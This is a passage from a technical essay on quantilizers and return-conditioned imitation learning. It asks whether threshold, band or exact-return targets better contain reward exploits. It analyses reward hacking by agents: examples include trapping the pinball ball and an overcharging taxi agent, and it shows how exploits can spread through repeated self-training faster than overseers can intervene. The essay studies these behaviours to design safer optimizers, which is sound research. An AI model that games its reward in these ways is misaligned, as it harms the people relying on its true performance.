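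Russo derives a formula for when a threshold helps, compared with a faithful success label that marks a trajectory as a success with probability equal to its return, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. At each state, the improvement from the threshold divided by the improvement from the label equals the product of two factors. The first is how much more sharply the threshold distinguishes between actions. The second is the correlation between an action's advantage for passing the threshold and its advantage in average return. Raising the threshold often increases the first factor, but the correlation can fall below zero once the threshold favors actions with volatile returns.

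Russo's trust-region theorem implies that conditioning on the faithful label can't lower the average return. Conditioning on this label also changes the mix of episodes only a little. Among the 10,000 recordings, it would raise the share of exploits from 0.1% to 0.4% and the share of skilled episodes from 0.9% to 1.4%.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* tests high return targets in a simulation where a retailer sets prices for 30 perishable items over 20 periods with random demand. Two return-conditioned networks learned from 500 recorded episodes and then received a target close to the best achievable average return. When the recorded prices were mostly sensible, the networks earned 96% to 97% of the optimum, about the same as plain imitation. When 90% of the recorded prices were random, they earned 86%, while plain imitation still earned at least 95%. The survey attributes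 the drop to a lack of good recorded episodes for the high target. Luck may also explain some of it, because good returns in mostly random data often come from high demand.

### A handful of recordings, or none

The calculations so far use the whole distribution D, but an agent learns from a sample. Suppose a log contains 1,000 episodes from the same three sources. A request for at least 80 then selects about 7 episodes on average, and a band from 79 to 81 selects about 2. One in ten such logs has no episode in the band. If ordinary and skilled returns vary continuously, no log contains an episode with a return of exactly 80.

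Small samples also make the number of exploits unpredictable. About 37% of these logs contain no exploit, and 26% contain two or more. A random draw from the selected episodes still stays within the cap of 1/q when averaged over all possible logs, but an operator deploys an agent trained on one log. If six episodes qualify and the agent memorizes them, it repeats each one, including any hidden faults, a sixth of the time.

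Filtered imitation is most vulnerable to this problem because it learns only from the selected episodes. A return-conditioned network can also learn from the rest of the log, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out that it has more to learn because it must represent behavior at every return.

### The coverage bound

The full form of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound shows how quickly the guarantee weakens as the target becomes rarer. Suppose every reward is between 0 and 1, an episode lasts H steps, and at each step the environment departs from its usual response with probability at most ε. As before, α is a lower limit on the probability of the exact target from any starting state. The average return of an ideal return-conditioned policy then falls short of the target by at most

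ε × (1/α + 2) × H².

The largest possible α is the exact share p for the starting state where the target is rarest. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a similar bound for filtered imitation. In that bound, α is a lower limit on the probability of reaching the cut-off, so the top share q replaces p.

Suppose episodes last 10 steps and ε = 0.0001. If 1% of episodes from every starting state reach the target and 0.1% hit it exactly, the threshold policy falls short of the target by at most 1.02 on average. The corresponding bound for the exact policy is 10.02, which guarantees nothing because no episode can earn more than 10.

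A two-action example shows that the shortfall can be severe. The safe action always returns 0.99, and the gamble returns 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. Demonstrators choose each action half the time. Only the gamble can return 1, so a policy conditioned on a return of exactly 1, or of at least 1, always gambles and averages 0.01. If the target is 0.99 instead, the exact policy always takes the safe action, while the threshold policy takes it 99% of the time and averages 0.98.

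The bound applies to a policy that has learned the conditional distribution perfectly. A second bound covers learning from N episodes. For an exact request, the error it allows is proportional to 1/α and to 1/N^(1/4). If the target becomes ten times rarer and nothing else changes, keeping the same guarantee takes 10,000 times as many episodes. For filtered imitation in a deterministic environment, rarity affects this bound through the number of episodes that pass the cut-off, so collecting ten times as many episodes would suffice. Both results are worst-case guarantees, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues don't know whether the fourth root is necessary.

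Sometimes neither request selects the good behavior unless the log is enormous. In another example, the agent first chooses between two branches of a deterministic task. In the better branch, one action gives a reward of 1 per step, but demonstrators take it only a tenth of the time, and the other action ends all further reward. In the worse branch, the rewarded action gives 0.5 per step, and demonstrators take it half the time.

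In the better branch, a return of 5 requires five rewarded steps, which happens with a probability of about 1 in 100,000. In the worse branch, it requires ten, which happens with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. A return of exactly 5, or of at least 5, is therefore evidence that the demonstrator chose the worse branch. Only returns too high for the worse branch to produce are evidence for the better one. If episodes last 20 steps, collecting even one recording with such a return takes about 10 billion episodes.

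Brandfonbrener and colleagues saw a similar failure in experiments with a simulated point moving around a plane. The point earned 1 per step inside a goal region and lost 1 per step in a ring around it. The training data was 100 recordings of a biased random walk that spent more time in the ring than in the goal, so few if any recordings had a positive return. Return-conditioned policies trained on this data never learned to achieve a positive return. When the reward increased gradually toward the goal, the same kinds of policies did well.

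### Above the highest recorded return

If D can't produce a return as high as the target, both conditional distributions are undefined. If D can produce one but the log contains none, the distributions exist, but the network has no examples from them to learn from. The network still outputs an action in either case.

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* describes very large targets as a standard way to evaluate return-conditioned models. When Chen and colleagues tested the Decision Transformer on Atari games, they set the target at about the highest return in the data for Breakout and Pong, and about five times the highest for Qbert and Seaquest. They concluded from games such as Seaquest that the model can sometimes extrapolate.

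The Decision Transformer's scores are weak evidence that requesting returns above the dataset maximum improves results. With targets of 2,500 on Qbert and 1,450 on Seaquest, it averaged 2,216 and 1,129 points, far above the dataset maximums that the targets imply, about 500 and 290. But plain imitation, which received no target, did about as well on both games. The high targets therefore seem to have made little difference, and the recorded returns and test scores may have been on different scales.

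Robot-control results are similar. Chen and colleagues trained a model on recordings of medium-skilled policies, then requested expert-level returns on Hopper and Walker, two simulated walking robots, and half that level on HalfCheetah. The model scored 67.6 on Hopper, 74.0 on Walker and 42.6 on HalfCheetah, compared with 63.9, 77.3 and 43.1 for plain imitation.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also saw a network fall back on imitation in a maze where no recording from the agent's starting area reached the goal. The network, which had no access to the history, followed the usual route when asked for a return that none of those recordings had. In one dataset, that route led to a place from which other recordings reached the goal, so the network succeeded. The network failed when the experimenters added recordings that left the start in another direction.

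Other networks do worse than imitation. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, tested RvS, a return-conditioned policy built on a small network. They set its target returns at 70%, 90% and 110% of the way from a random policy's return to an expert's.

| Recordings | 70% target | 90% target | 110% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-skilled | 43.1 | 36.8 | 25.5 |
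| HalfCheetah, agent in training | 15.2 | 9.6 | 5.2 |
| Hopper, medium-skilled and expert | 65.0 | 96.2 | 106.5 |
| Walker, medium-skilled and expert | 65.1 | 69.2 | 106.2 |

Requesting a higher return raised the score when the data included expert episodes, but lowered it on the HalfCheetah recordings without them, in one case to well below what imitation achieved. An operator can't tell from either change how the network altered the probabilities of rare actions, and the amplification cap gives no limit when the conditional distribution is undefined.

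Extrapolation can also improve performance. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a diffusion world model, a network that takes a target return and predicts several future steps at once by gradually removing noise. On nine D4RL datasets, the targets that led to better performance were usually above the highest return in the data, and the model's predictions were generally more accurate with such targets too. Operators therefore have a practical reason to request returns for which the data provide no guarantee.

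### Letting the data set the target

To avoid requesting impossible returns, Liu and colleagues' method, R²CSL, estimates the highest future return recorded from the current state and conditions the policy on exactly that return. It chooses a new target at every step, so after a poor start it can still aim for the best continuation in the data. In a deterministic environment, this lets the agent combine good parts of different episodes. Choosing a new target at every step also means amplification factors can multiply from step to step. When outcomes depend on chance, the best recorded return may be the result of luck. In the two-action example, that return is 1, so R²CSL would always gamble.

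The highest return is hard for a network to estimate reliably, so Liu and colleagues instead estimate a value high in the return distribution. They compare quantile regression, which estimates the return that a chosen fraction of the data falls below, with expectile regression, the method behind Reinformer's targets. The table gives total scores over nine D4RL datasets.

| Level | Expectile regression | Quantile regression |
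|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 521 | 559 |
| 0.99 | 588 | 602 |
| 0.999 | 586 | 623 |

RvS with fixed targets scored between 491 and 524 in total. Raising the level from 0.9 to 0.99 helped both versions. Liu and colleagues write that extreme outliers at 0.999 can hurt the expectile version, and its score on the medium-skilled Hopper recordings fell from 54.5 to 46.4. They also write that the quantile version stopped improving at 0.999, although its total rose by 21 points. Most of that gain came from two datasets recorded during training, and results on the Hopper one varied widely between training runs. The quantile version's score fell from 100.8 to 92.2 on the Hopper recordings that included an expert.

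The best level depends on how rare the good behavior is. In a simple maze, Liu and colleagues varied the share of recordings that went directly to the goal. At 10%, a level of 0.95 worked and 0.85 failed. At 1%, the agent needed 0.99, and 0.90 failed. Their theorem for quantile regression gives a similar rule for deterministic tasks. If the best return from each state has a share of at least c, a level above 1 − c/2 will find it, given enough data.

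The rule also applies to behavior the designer doesn't want. In the three-source example, quantile regression at level 0.99 would set a target of about 78, close to the skilled average. Any level above 0.999 would set it at 200 and select only exploits. Expectile regression at 0.999 would set a target of about 125, a return that none of the 10,000 episodes is likely to have.

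## Whether leaving out the highest returns is safer

A quantilizer sometimes picks the highest-scoring option, which a maximizer would always pick. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Alex Altair asked why anyone would want it to do so. A quantilizer could draw only from options between the 90th and 99th percentiles, not from everything above the 90th, or it could always take the option at the 99th percentile instead of drawing at random. Requesting a band of returns matches the first suggestion, and requesting an exact return is close to the second.

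AISafety.info's *Would it help to cut off the top few percent* says that doing so would probably make a quantilizer-like system safer, but that proving this would require many extra assumptions about the utility function or the base distribution. Most of the disagreement is about which assumptions to make.

### Why the highest scores look suspicious

A very high score requires a good trajectory, a scoring error in its favor, or both, so these errors are more common among the highest returns. They may also be hard to find. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) describes judges that agree with the true reward on a model's typical outputs but overrate a few rare ones. On two tasks, writing clinical notes and a controlled test of sycophancy, correcting the judge with expert labels on the model's own typical outputs did not fix the overrating.

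In the three-output example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the rare hack has the highest proxy score, 0.64, and the best common output scores 0.62. A request for exactly 0.62 always produces the best output, whose acceptability is 0.9. A request for at least 0.62 produces the hack about 4% of the time, which lowers the average acceptability only to 0.88. Leaving out the highest returns therefore matters little when the top share is large and hacks are rare.

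Leaving out the highest returns can also do harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways true reward can change as selection on a proxy gets stronger: it can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The average true value at each return can follow the same patterns. Cutting off the top helps if true value rises and then falls. If true value keeps rising, the cut discards the best recordings, and if it falls and then rises, a target in the middle may be the worst one available.

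### The price of a cut when faults could be anywhere

Taylor's optimality proof provides an answer to Altair. A band from the 90th to the 99th percentile contains 9% of D, so its amplification cap is 11.1, compared with 10 for the whole top 10%. If a designer knows only the average hidden cost, and not which recordings it comes from, choosing the band means giving up the highest returns for a slightly worse guarantee.

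One reader of *explained simply quantilizers*, a short introduction to quantilization, suggested sampling from the 85th to the 95th percentile, because the options with the most extreme scores are often not the best. Another doubted that this would help much, since the lower range would usually contain bad options too.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017) reaches a similar conclusion by counting corrupted states. Its agent picks at random among the n states whose observed reward is at least δ. If at most m of those states are corrupted, and a corrupted state may have a true reward of zero, the average true reward is at least δ × (1 − m/n). With δ = 0.8, 100 states and 5 corrupted ones, the guarantee is 0.76. Removing the 20 highest-scoring states lowers it to 0.75, because all 5 corrupted states could be among the 80 that remain. If only 10 states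 remained, the guarantee would be 0.4.

These losses are small for a small cut, so a designer with even a rough idea of where the costs are may prefer to make one. Suppose an operator removes the top t of the recordings from a top share of q. Suppose also that the removed recordings account for a fraction s of the hidden cost in the whole dataset. The expected cost of the remaining band is then at most

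(1 − s) × E_D[c] / (q − t).

This is lower than the threshold's bound, E_D[c]/q, whenever s is greater than t/q. For the band from the 90th to the 99th percentile, this condition holds if the top 1% of recordings account for more than 10% of the hidden cost, which anyone who worries about exploits probably already believes.

Leaving out the highest returns also lowers the mean return, so the cut must remove more of the hidden cost to be worthwhile. In the twenty trajectories, changing the request from at least 8 to between 8 and 9 excludes the trajectory that scored 30 and lowers the mean return from 12.6 to 8.25. If the hidden cost averages 1.5 under D, the threshold guarantees a true value of 6.6 and the band guarantees 0.75 + 7.5s, where s is the excluded trajectory's share of the hidden cost. The cut is therefore worthwhile only if that share is at least 78%.

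### Cutting where the estimates are noisy

Jeremy Gillen, who had already worked on the problem, replied to Altair that the answer depends on how the designer describes the proxy's errors. Taylor's 2016 post limits the average gap between the proxy and the true value over the base distribution. An error of a given size in a trajectory of a given probability counts equally toward that limit whether the trajectory's return is high or low.

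Gillen instead gives the agent a probability distribution over the true value of each option, and limits how surprising the true values are on average. Surprise is the negative log of the probability density the agent assigned to the true value. As in Taylor's post, the agent then chooses the distribution over options with the best worst case.

Under this limit, a large error adds little surprise where the agent was already unsure. Suppose the agent's estimate for an option is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the true value is 0.5 below the center. The extra surprise, compared with a true value at the center, is 0.5²/(2σ²). That is 12.5 for σ = 0.1 but only 0.5 for σ = 0.5, so in the worst case the big disappointments occur where the estimates are noisy. In Gillen's toy examples, the best distribution is often a quantilizer, but when the estimates for the top options are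 too noisy, the best distribution leaves those options out.

The cut is there because of noise, so a high score justifies it only if high scores come with noisier estimates. Return labels don't show how noisy the estimates are, so an operator who wanted Gillen's distribution would need to estimate separately how reliable each return is.

With such an estimate, the operator may not need a band. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies a language model that writes N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The paper's method lowers the scores of responses the system is uncertain about, instead of keeping the choice close to the original model. Applied to recordings, the same idea would lower a return of 30 from an unfamiliar kind of episode, but not a 30 from a well-understood kind.

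### When the designer knows how errors are distributed

Gillen also agreed with part of Altair's second suggestion. If the designer knows how the true values and the errors are distributed, the designer can calculate the best percentile, and the agent should then always take the option at that percentile.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the effect of selecting for a high proxy depends heavily on how its errors are distributed. They write the proxy as a true value V plus an independent error X, and condition on the proxy being at least t. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, the average of V approaches what it was without selection as t grows. If the tail of the errors shrinks faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average of V grows without limit as t grows.

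A normal distribution is light-tailed in this sense. If V and X both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average true value at a proxy score of u is u/2. The average true value is then 1.46 across the top 5% of scores and 1.16 at the 95th percentile, so leaving out the highest scores would only lower the average true value.

Now suppose that one score in 100 is noise, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 regardless of the true value. Most scores above 4.3 are then noise. The average true value at an exact score peaks at 1.90, when the score is 4.3, and no threshold gives an average above 1.43. The next table also gives the results if only one score in 10,000 is noise.

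| Request | True value, 1 in 100 noise | True value, 1 in 10,000 noise |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | 1.43 | 1.75 |
| 3 to 5 | 1.67 | 1.74 |
| Exactly 4.3 | 1.90 | 2.15 |
| Exactly 5.9 | 0.36 | 2.75 |

A designer who believed that one score in 10,000 was noise would ask for exactly 5.9 and expect a true value of 2.75. If the real rate was one in 100, the expected true value would be 0.36. Gillen warned that these calculations can be sensitive to small mistakes about the distributions. The band from 3 to 5 is much less sensitive to them. It does nearly as well as the threshold when noise is very rare and clearly better when noise is less rare, although its cap in the second case is 58 instead of 49.

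*AISC team report*, by a group Gillen led at the research program AI Safety Camp in 2023, works through several such cases. In one, the team drew the standard deviation of each option's error separately at random, and moderate proxy scores have much higher expected true values than extreme ones. In another, the errors cluster around −1, 0 and 1, and the expected true value rises and falls more than once as the score increases.

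A simplified version of the clustered case shows a danger specific to exact requests. Suppose errors are −1, 0 or 1, each equally likely, and true values are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, with an average of 0. A score of exactly 0.6 then requires an error of 1 and a true value of −0.4, so a request for exactly 0.6 would select behavior far worse than average. A request for at least 0.6 would select behavior with an average true value of 0.05, slightly better than average. When errors are independent of true values, an exact request can still lower the average true value, but a threshold request can't, because a better trajectory is always at least as likely to reach the threshold.

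Independence is a strong assumption, though, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably violate it. An exploit is one example, since the behavior that inflates the score also does the damage. They examined two reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by another language model. This suggests light-tailed errors, and so a weak case for leaving out the highest returns, but only if the errors don't depend on the quality of the text.

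### Armstrong's diagrams

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong plotted options by their proxy score and their hidden cost. In his main diagram, most options have a low score and a low cost. Fewer have a higher score and a low cost, and very few have the highest scores and high costs.

A quantilizer's performance here depends on the top share it selects from. With a suitable share, nearly all the selected options are good and do little harm. Too large a share brings in many mediocre options, and too small a share leaves only harmful ones. The log of 10,000 episodes from three sources fits this pattern, and a band around 80 excluded its exploits. Leaving out the highest returns therefore works in this diagram if the operator knows where the harmful group begins. An exact target inside that group does as badly as a threshold there.

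In a second diagram, only harmful options score high, which Armstrong regards mainly as a sign that the designer chose a terrible proxy. Asking for a lower return limits the damage. Asking for an exact, moderate return limits it further, because a threshold at the same level also allows the more harmful options above it. Neither request can produce good behavior that scores well, because no such behavior exists in this case.

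Armstrong also suggested selecting the options whose score is within n% of the maximum, instead of the top n% of options. For recorded trajectories, this means requesting a return at or above a threshold based on the highest recorded return. In the twenty trajectories, "within 10% of the best" means a return of at least 27, which selects only the trajectory that returned 30. Armstrong expected this design to select mediocre options less often, but to more often leave only harmful ones to choose from.

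Leaving out the highest returns would work best on a task with a capped score and an easy, safe solution. Armstrong's example is an AI that must make one paperclip and has the machinery for it within reach. Many safe plans would then score close to the maximum. But if the score has a hard cap, asking for exactly the maximum selects the same trajectories as asking for at least the maximum, because there are no higher returns to leave out.

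### What Carey's theorems guarantee

Carey sorts problems by how good or bad the hidden part of a trajectory's true value can be. In every case, the hidden part averages at least −k under D and may be anywhere in the recordings.

Suppose first that the hidden part never exceeds some limit b. Then b minus the hidden part is never negative and averages at most b + k under D, so the cost bound applies to it. This gives

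expected true value under Q ≥ E_Q[R] − k/q − b × (1 − q)/q.

When b = 0, this reduces to the earlier guarantee. The table below gives the guaranteed true value for the twenty trajectories when k = 1.5. For an exact request or a band, the share of D it selects replaces q.

| Request | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate everything | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| At least 5 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
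| At least 8 | 6.6 | 3.6 | −2.4 |
| 8 to 9 | 0.75 | −3.25 | −11.25 |
| Exactly 8 | −2 | −7.7 | −19 |

Hidden benefits make every kind of selection riskier, especially narrower requests, because benefits in the discarded recordings may have offset harm in the ones that remain. As b grows, the best threshold falls from 8 to 5, and by b = 3 plain imitation has the best guarantee.

Now suppose that hidden losses can't exceed L but hidden benefits have no limit. Every trajectory a request selects could then have the full loss L, while large benefits in the discarded trajectories keep the average under D acceptable. A request that discards anything therefore guarantees only its mean return minus L, so leaving out the highest returns can only lower the guarantee. The guarantee is 8 − L for exactly 8, 12.6 − L for at least 8 and 30 − L for always choosing the 30. Carey proves that the best guarantee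 always comes from either imitation or the highest-scoring option. Here it comes from the highest-scoring option if L is less than 27.1.

If hidden benefits and losses are both unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee. An agent that departs from D must make some trajectory more common and another less common. If the first has a huge hidden loss and the second has a matching benefit, the two average to zero under D, but the agent gets more of the loss and less of the benefit, and can do extremely badly. MIRI's announcement of Taylor's proposal mentions the same weakness, that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility.

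None of these cases favors cutting off the top, because in none of them does the designer know anything about where the costs are.

### Carey's three experiments

In 2019 Carey trained quantilizers on human recordings of three simulated tasks whose proxy reward differed from the true one.

| Task | Recordings | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reaching the goal quickly |
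| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Staying up and moving forward |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball |

The reported results cover top shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, though the description of the method gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5. Carey compared the quantilizers with plain imitation and with reinforcement learning agents that maximized the proxy. Those agents exploited the proxy on all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the one-legged hopping robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball.

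The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizing agents on every task, but they did not always beat imitation. On Hopper, the quantilizer with a top share of 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, and larger shares made little difference. On Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperformed the baselines on these tasks is therefore too strong.

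Quantilization did best on Hopper, even though only Video Pinball has a theoretical guarantee, because it is the only one of the three tasks where the hidden part can't be positive. In the human recordings for Hopper, leaning forward was correlated with good performance, so selecting for the proxy also selected for skill. Sample size may also have mattered, since the top 1% contains about 38 recordings for Hopper, 9 for Mountain Car and 4 for Video Pinball. The amplification cap also didn't strictly apply to the Hopper agents, because they averaged their predicted movements instead of drawing one at random.

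All of these quantilizers used a threshold, so the experiments can't show whether an exact return or a band would have done better. Kolb's *Scalable Soft Optimization* planned further tests, either in standard environments with deliberate flaws in the reward or on small language models. These tests would compare threshold conditioning with exponential tilting, but wouldn't include requests for an exact return. A direct comparison would train a policy for each kind of request on the same recordings, including known exploits, and measure the true reward.

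### Does a quantilizer add danger as fast as it adds ability?

Adam Jermyn raises a more general objection in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. His base distribution is a model that has learned to imitate people. A single draw from it is about as capable and as safe as a random person. It is very unlikely to take over the world and equally unlikely to solve quantum chemistry, since both are rare under the base distribution. Drawing many times and keeping the best result makes both more likely. The model might then imitate an exceptional biologist on an exceptional day, or a deceptive AI pretending to be one. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base model to the extent that it is more powerful.

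The arithmetic of conditioning supports part of this. A threshold request multiplies the probability of every trajectory it selects by the same factor, so the ratio of brilliant to disastrous trajectories above the threshold is the same as under D. The agent improves on D only by discarding the trajectories below the threshold. Requesting a band of returns or an exact return improves the ratio only if disasters tend to score higher than useful behavior.

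Leaving out the highest returns could realistically work for stacking blocks and similar tasks, where a good human performance is enough. It is much less promising for curing cancer, as another reply to Altair pointed out, because the designer wants a result that people almost never achieve, and confining the agent to what people usually do would exclude it.

Jermyn also objects to the amount of computation required. Finding one option in the top thousandth takes about 1,000 draws but halves the set of options only about ten times. The same resources might be better used to build a bigger model and train it more.

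One of the people who replied to Jermyn argued that quantilizers only need to be safer than systems that maximize, on tasks where the base distribution is safe and a little filtering is enough, rather than safer than the model they draw from. The commenter thought the bigger danger was that the training data were unsafe to begin with, and that training a second model on the filtered outputs might avoid the extra computation.

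Another commenter wrote that the guarantee fails if the hidden cost of an action has no upper limit, and Jermyn doubted that useful limits exist. Taylor's bound requires only that the average cost under D be finite. But a one-in-a-billion catastrophe can dominate that average, and a log of ordinary length would not include it.

A third reply noted that the problem is easier when the training data include rewards, since an operator can then condition on a reward in the top 5% of those seen so far. But Jermyn's tradeoff remains. Taylor's paper contains one idea that might change it, which MIRI calls "targeted-impact" quantilization. The designer specifies a restricted domain in which the agent must have a low impact, and the agent's gain from optimizing may exceed the harm it adds. Jermyn could not see how this would escape the tradeoff, because the resulting algorithm looked the same.

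The choice between the two requests therefore depends on what the designer knows about the errors in the returns.

| What the designer knows or assumes | Preferable request |
|---|---|
| Hidden costs are never negative and could be anywhere | At least r |
| A limited number of recordings have corrupted returns, anywhere in the ranking | At least r, with a large top share |
| The highest returns hold most of the hidden cost | A band that ends below them |
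| Some returns are much less reliable than others | At least r, after marking down the unreliable returns |
| Errors are independent of true value and light-tailed | At least r |
| Errors are independent and heavy-tailed, with a known distribution | Exactly the return with the highest expected true value |
| Errors are independent and heavy-tailed, with a roughly known distribution | A band around that return |
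| Hidden losses are limited and hidden benefits are not | Neither: imitate everything or take the highest return |
| Hidden losses and benefits are both unlimited | Neither: imitate everything |
| Only costly behavior scores high | Neither: replace the proxy |

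## When the agent's own episodes join the data

An agent that imitates a fixed set of recordings can't do much better than the best of them. To do better, it can act in the environment, add its own episodes to the data and train again. Because the data then change after every round, a cap of 1/q on each round no longer limits how far the agent ends up from the people it first copied.

### Online Decision Transformer

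Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022), in *Online Decision Transformer*, built a loop of this kind. The system first trains on recordings as usual. It then fills a memory, called a replay buffer, with the recordings with the highest returns. After that, it repeatedly plays one episode with a target return, replaces the oldest episode in the buffer with the new one, and trains on the buffer for 300 updates. For training, the system labels each episode with the return achieved, not the one the operator requested. Without this relabeling, the agent soon stopped improving.

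The agent also samples its actions randomly to try new things, and training pushes the average randomness of those actions above a minimum. After 200,000 steps of practice, its score on the medium-skilled Hopper dataset rose from 67 to 98. That dataset accounts for more than half of the total gain over eight datasets of simulated walking and running, and scores on three of the others changed by less than a point.

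During practice, the target is fixed at twice an expert's return, more than any episode can achieve, so the network has to extrapolate. Zheng and colleagues also tried setting the target at a percentile of the returns in the buffer. The fixed target worked better, and high percentiles worked better than low ones. The comparison measured performance, so it doesn't show which rule is safer.

Practice also weakened the effect of the target. Before practice, the Hopper agent's return rose with the requested return up to about 0.85 on the scale of Zheng and colleagues' plot. Afterward, it leveled off at a request of about 0.1. They suggest that the agent had settled on something close to a single policy. An operator worried about such an agent could not count on making it milder by requesting a lower return.

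### A target that moves with the data

*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (Marks, 2022) proposes using such a loop to make a capable agent safer. People who don't want broken vases seldom break any while being recorded, so an agent that imitates them will seldom break any, even if breaking vases doesn't affect its score. Training on its own episodes would then let the agent outperform the people it imitated.

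Marks prefers setting the target at a percentile of the returns so far, such as the 95th, and raising it as returns improve. The post calls this a quantilizer. That term fits the agent Marks describes in the comments, which aims for the top 5%, but not an agent that aims for the exact return at one percentile.

The difference grows over repeated rounds. Suppose for now that the environment is deterministic, that the network learns perfectly, and that each round's episodes replace all the earlier data. The table starts from the twenty trajectories and uses Taylor's tie rule for the top share.

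| Rule | Mean return, round 1 | Mean return, round 2 | Chance of the 30, round 1 | Chance of the 30, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 8 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 20% | 20% |
| Exactly 8 | 8 | 8 | 0% | 0% |
| Top 20% | 13.75 | 30 | 25% | 100% |
| Exactly the 80th percentile | 8 | 8 | 0% | 0% |

With a fixed threshold, every episode passes after the first round, so later rounds discard nothing. Keeping some of the old recordings makes no difference, because the trajectories above the threshold keep the same proportions relative to one another. However many rounds follow, the agent's probability of producing any trajectory stays at most 1/q times the demonstrators' probability.

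Training on a fixed exact target also settles at once. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves that repeated training on exact commands converges to optimal behavior in deterministic environments with finitely many states. "Optimal" here means carrying out the command as reliably as possible, so an agent told to score 8 learns to score 8.

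If each round selects a fixed top share q, the return threshold rises from round to round. The second round selects the top share of the first round's top share, so after k rounds the agent draws from the top q^k of the original demonstrations, with a cap of 1/q^k. For q = 0.1, each round is a proper quantilizer with a cap of 10, but the cap relative to the original demonstrations is 1,000 after three rounds. In the log of 10,000 episodes from three sources, exploits would go from 0.1% of the data to 1%, then 10%, then 100%.

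An exact target set at a percentile of the agent's returns stops rising when every new episode hits it. For example, when all the new episodes score 8, their 80th percentile is also 8. But the target keeps rising if the achieved returns vary. Suppose a taxi agent's takings scatter around its target with a standard deviation of $20. The 95th percentile of the new log is then about $33 above the old target, so the target rises by about $33 a round for as long as the agent can keep up. For the driver with exponential takings, conditioning on the top 5% would raise the threshold by $300 a round.

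### Repeated selection as a method of optimization

Engineers already use the top-share rule when they want a maximizer. The cross-entropy method tries a batch of solutions, keeps a fixed percentage with the highest scores, concentrates its search on those and repeats. In *Cross-Entropy Method (CEM)*, from the reinforcement learning library skrl, the solutions are episodes. The program computes each episode's return, finds the return at a chosen percentile, and keeps the states and actions from episodes at or above it. In a single round, it selects episodes the same way a quantilizer does.

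When luck affects the scores, the method optimizes a quantile of the scores rather than their average. Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013) show this in *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* and offer a variant that does optimize the average. Suppose that one action always returns 0.6, while a gamble returns 1 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, and that demonstrators choose each half the time. The top 10% of episodes are then all winning gambles. An agent that keeps only these episodes gambles every time from the next round on, because the gamble has the higher 90th percentile, and its average return falls from 0.4 to 0.2. If it keeps the top 50% instead, the gamble's share drops to 20%, then 8%, and eventually to almost nothing, because the gamble has the lower median.

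Chance also undermines the reassuring result for a fixed threshold. Suppose drivers overcharge everyone on one shift in 1,000, which always brings the takings up to the target, and honest shifts reach it half the time. In the first round, a threshold request can make any behavior at most about 2 times as likely as it was among the demonstrators. But each round doubles the odds of overcharging, because the half of honest shifts that miss the target drop out. After ten rounds, the agent overcharges on about half its shifts, roughly 500 times as often as the demonstrators did.

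Russo makes the connection with ordinary reinforcement learning exact. Let ρ be the agent's success rate, and let ∇ stand for the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters raises a quantity fastest. The success rate is the sum of P(τ) over successful trajectories, and the gradient of P(τ) is P(τ) × ∇log P(τ), so

∇ρ = ρ × (average of ∇log P(τ) over successful trajectories).

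The average on the right is the direction in which training moves the network when it starts to imitate its own successes. If the agent collects fresh episodes after every such step, the procedure is REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method for increasing the success rate, with a rescaled step size. Taking many steps on the same episodes instead moves the policy toward the success-conditioned policy, which is the cautious update in Russo's trust-region theorem.

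If success means meeting a fixed threshold r, REINFORCE maximizes the probability of a return of at least r, and if it means matching a fixed target, the probability of a return of exactly r. Neither objective gives extra credit for exceeding r. If success instead means a return in the top share of episodes, the cutoff rises as returns improve. Progress can also stop early because, as Russo notes, nothing in the method forces the agent to explore.

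### How fast would an exploit spread?

So far, the agent has only reweighted behaviors that demonstrators sometimes show. Practice is meant to produce new behaviors too, and if a behavior has zero probability under D, there is no finite limit on how many times more likely the agent can be to produce it than D is. A new behavior that earns a high return by exploiting a flaw in the reward could then enter the data by accident.

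Marks expected it to spread slowly enough for people to step in. A commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that a capable network learns a model of its environment, so a single success could be enough to change its strategy. Suppose returns had looked normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and then one episode scored 10,000. The network would revise its estimate of the whole distribution, including the 95th percentile, and would aim for 10,000 from then on.

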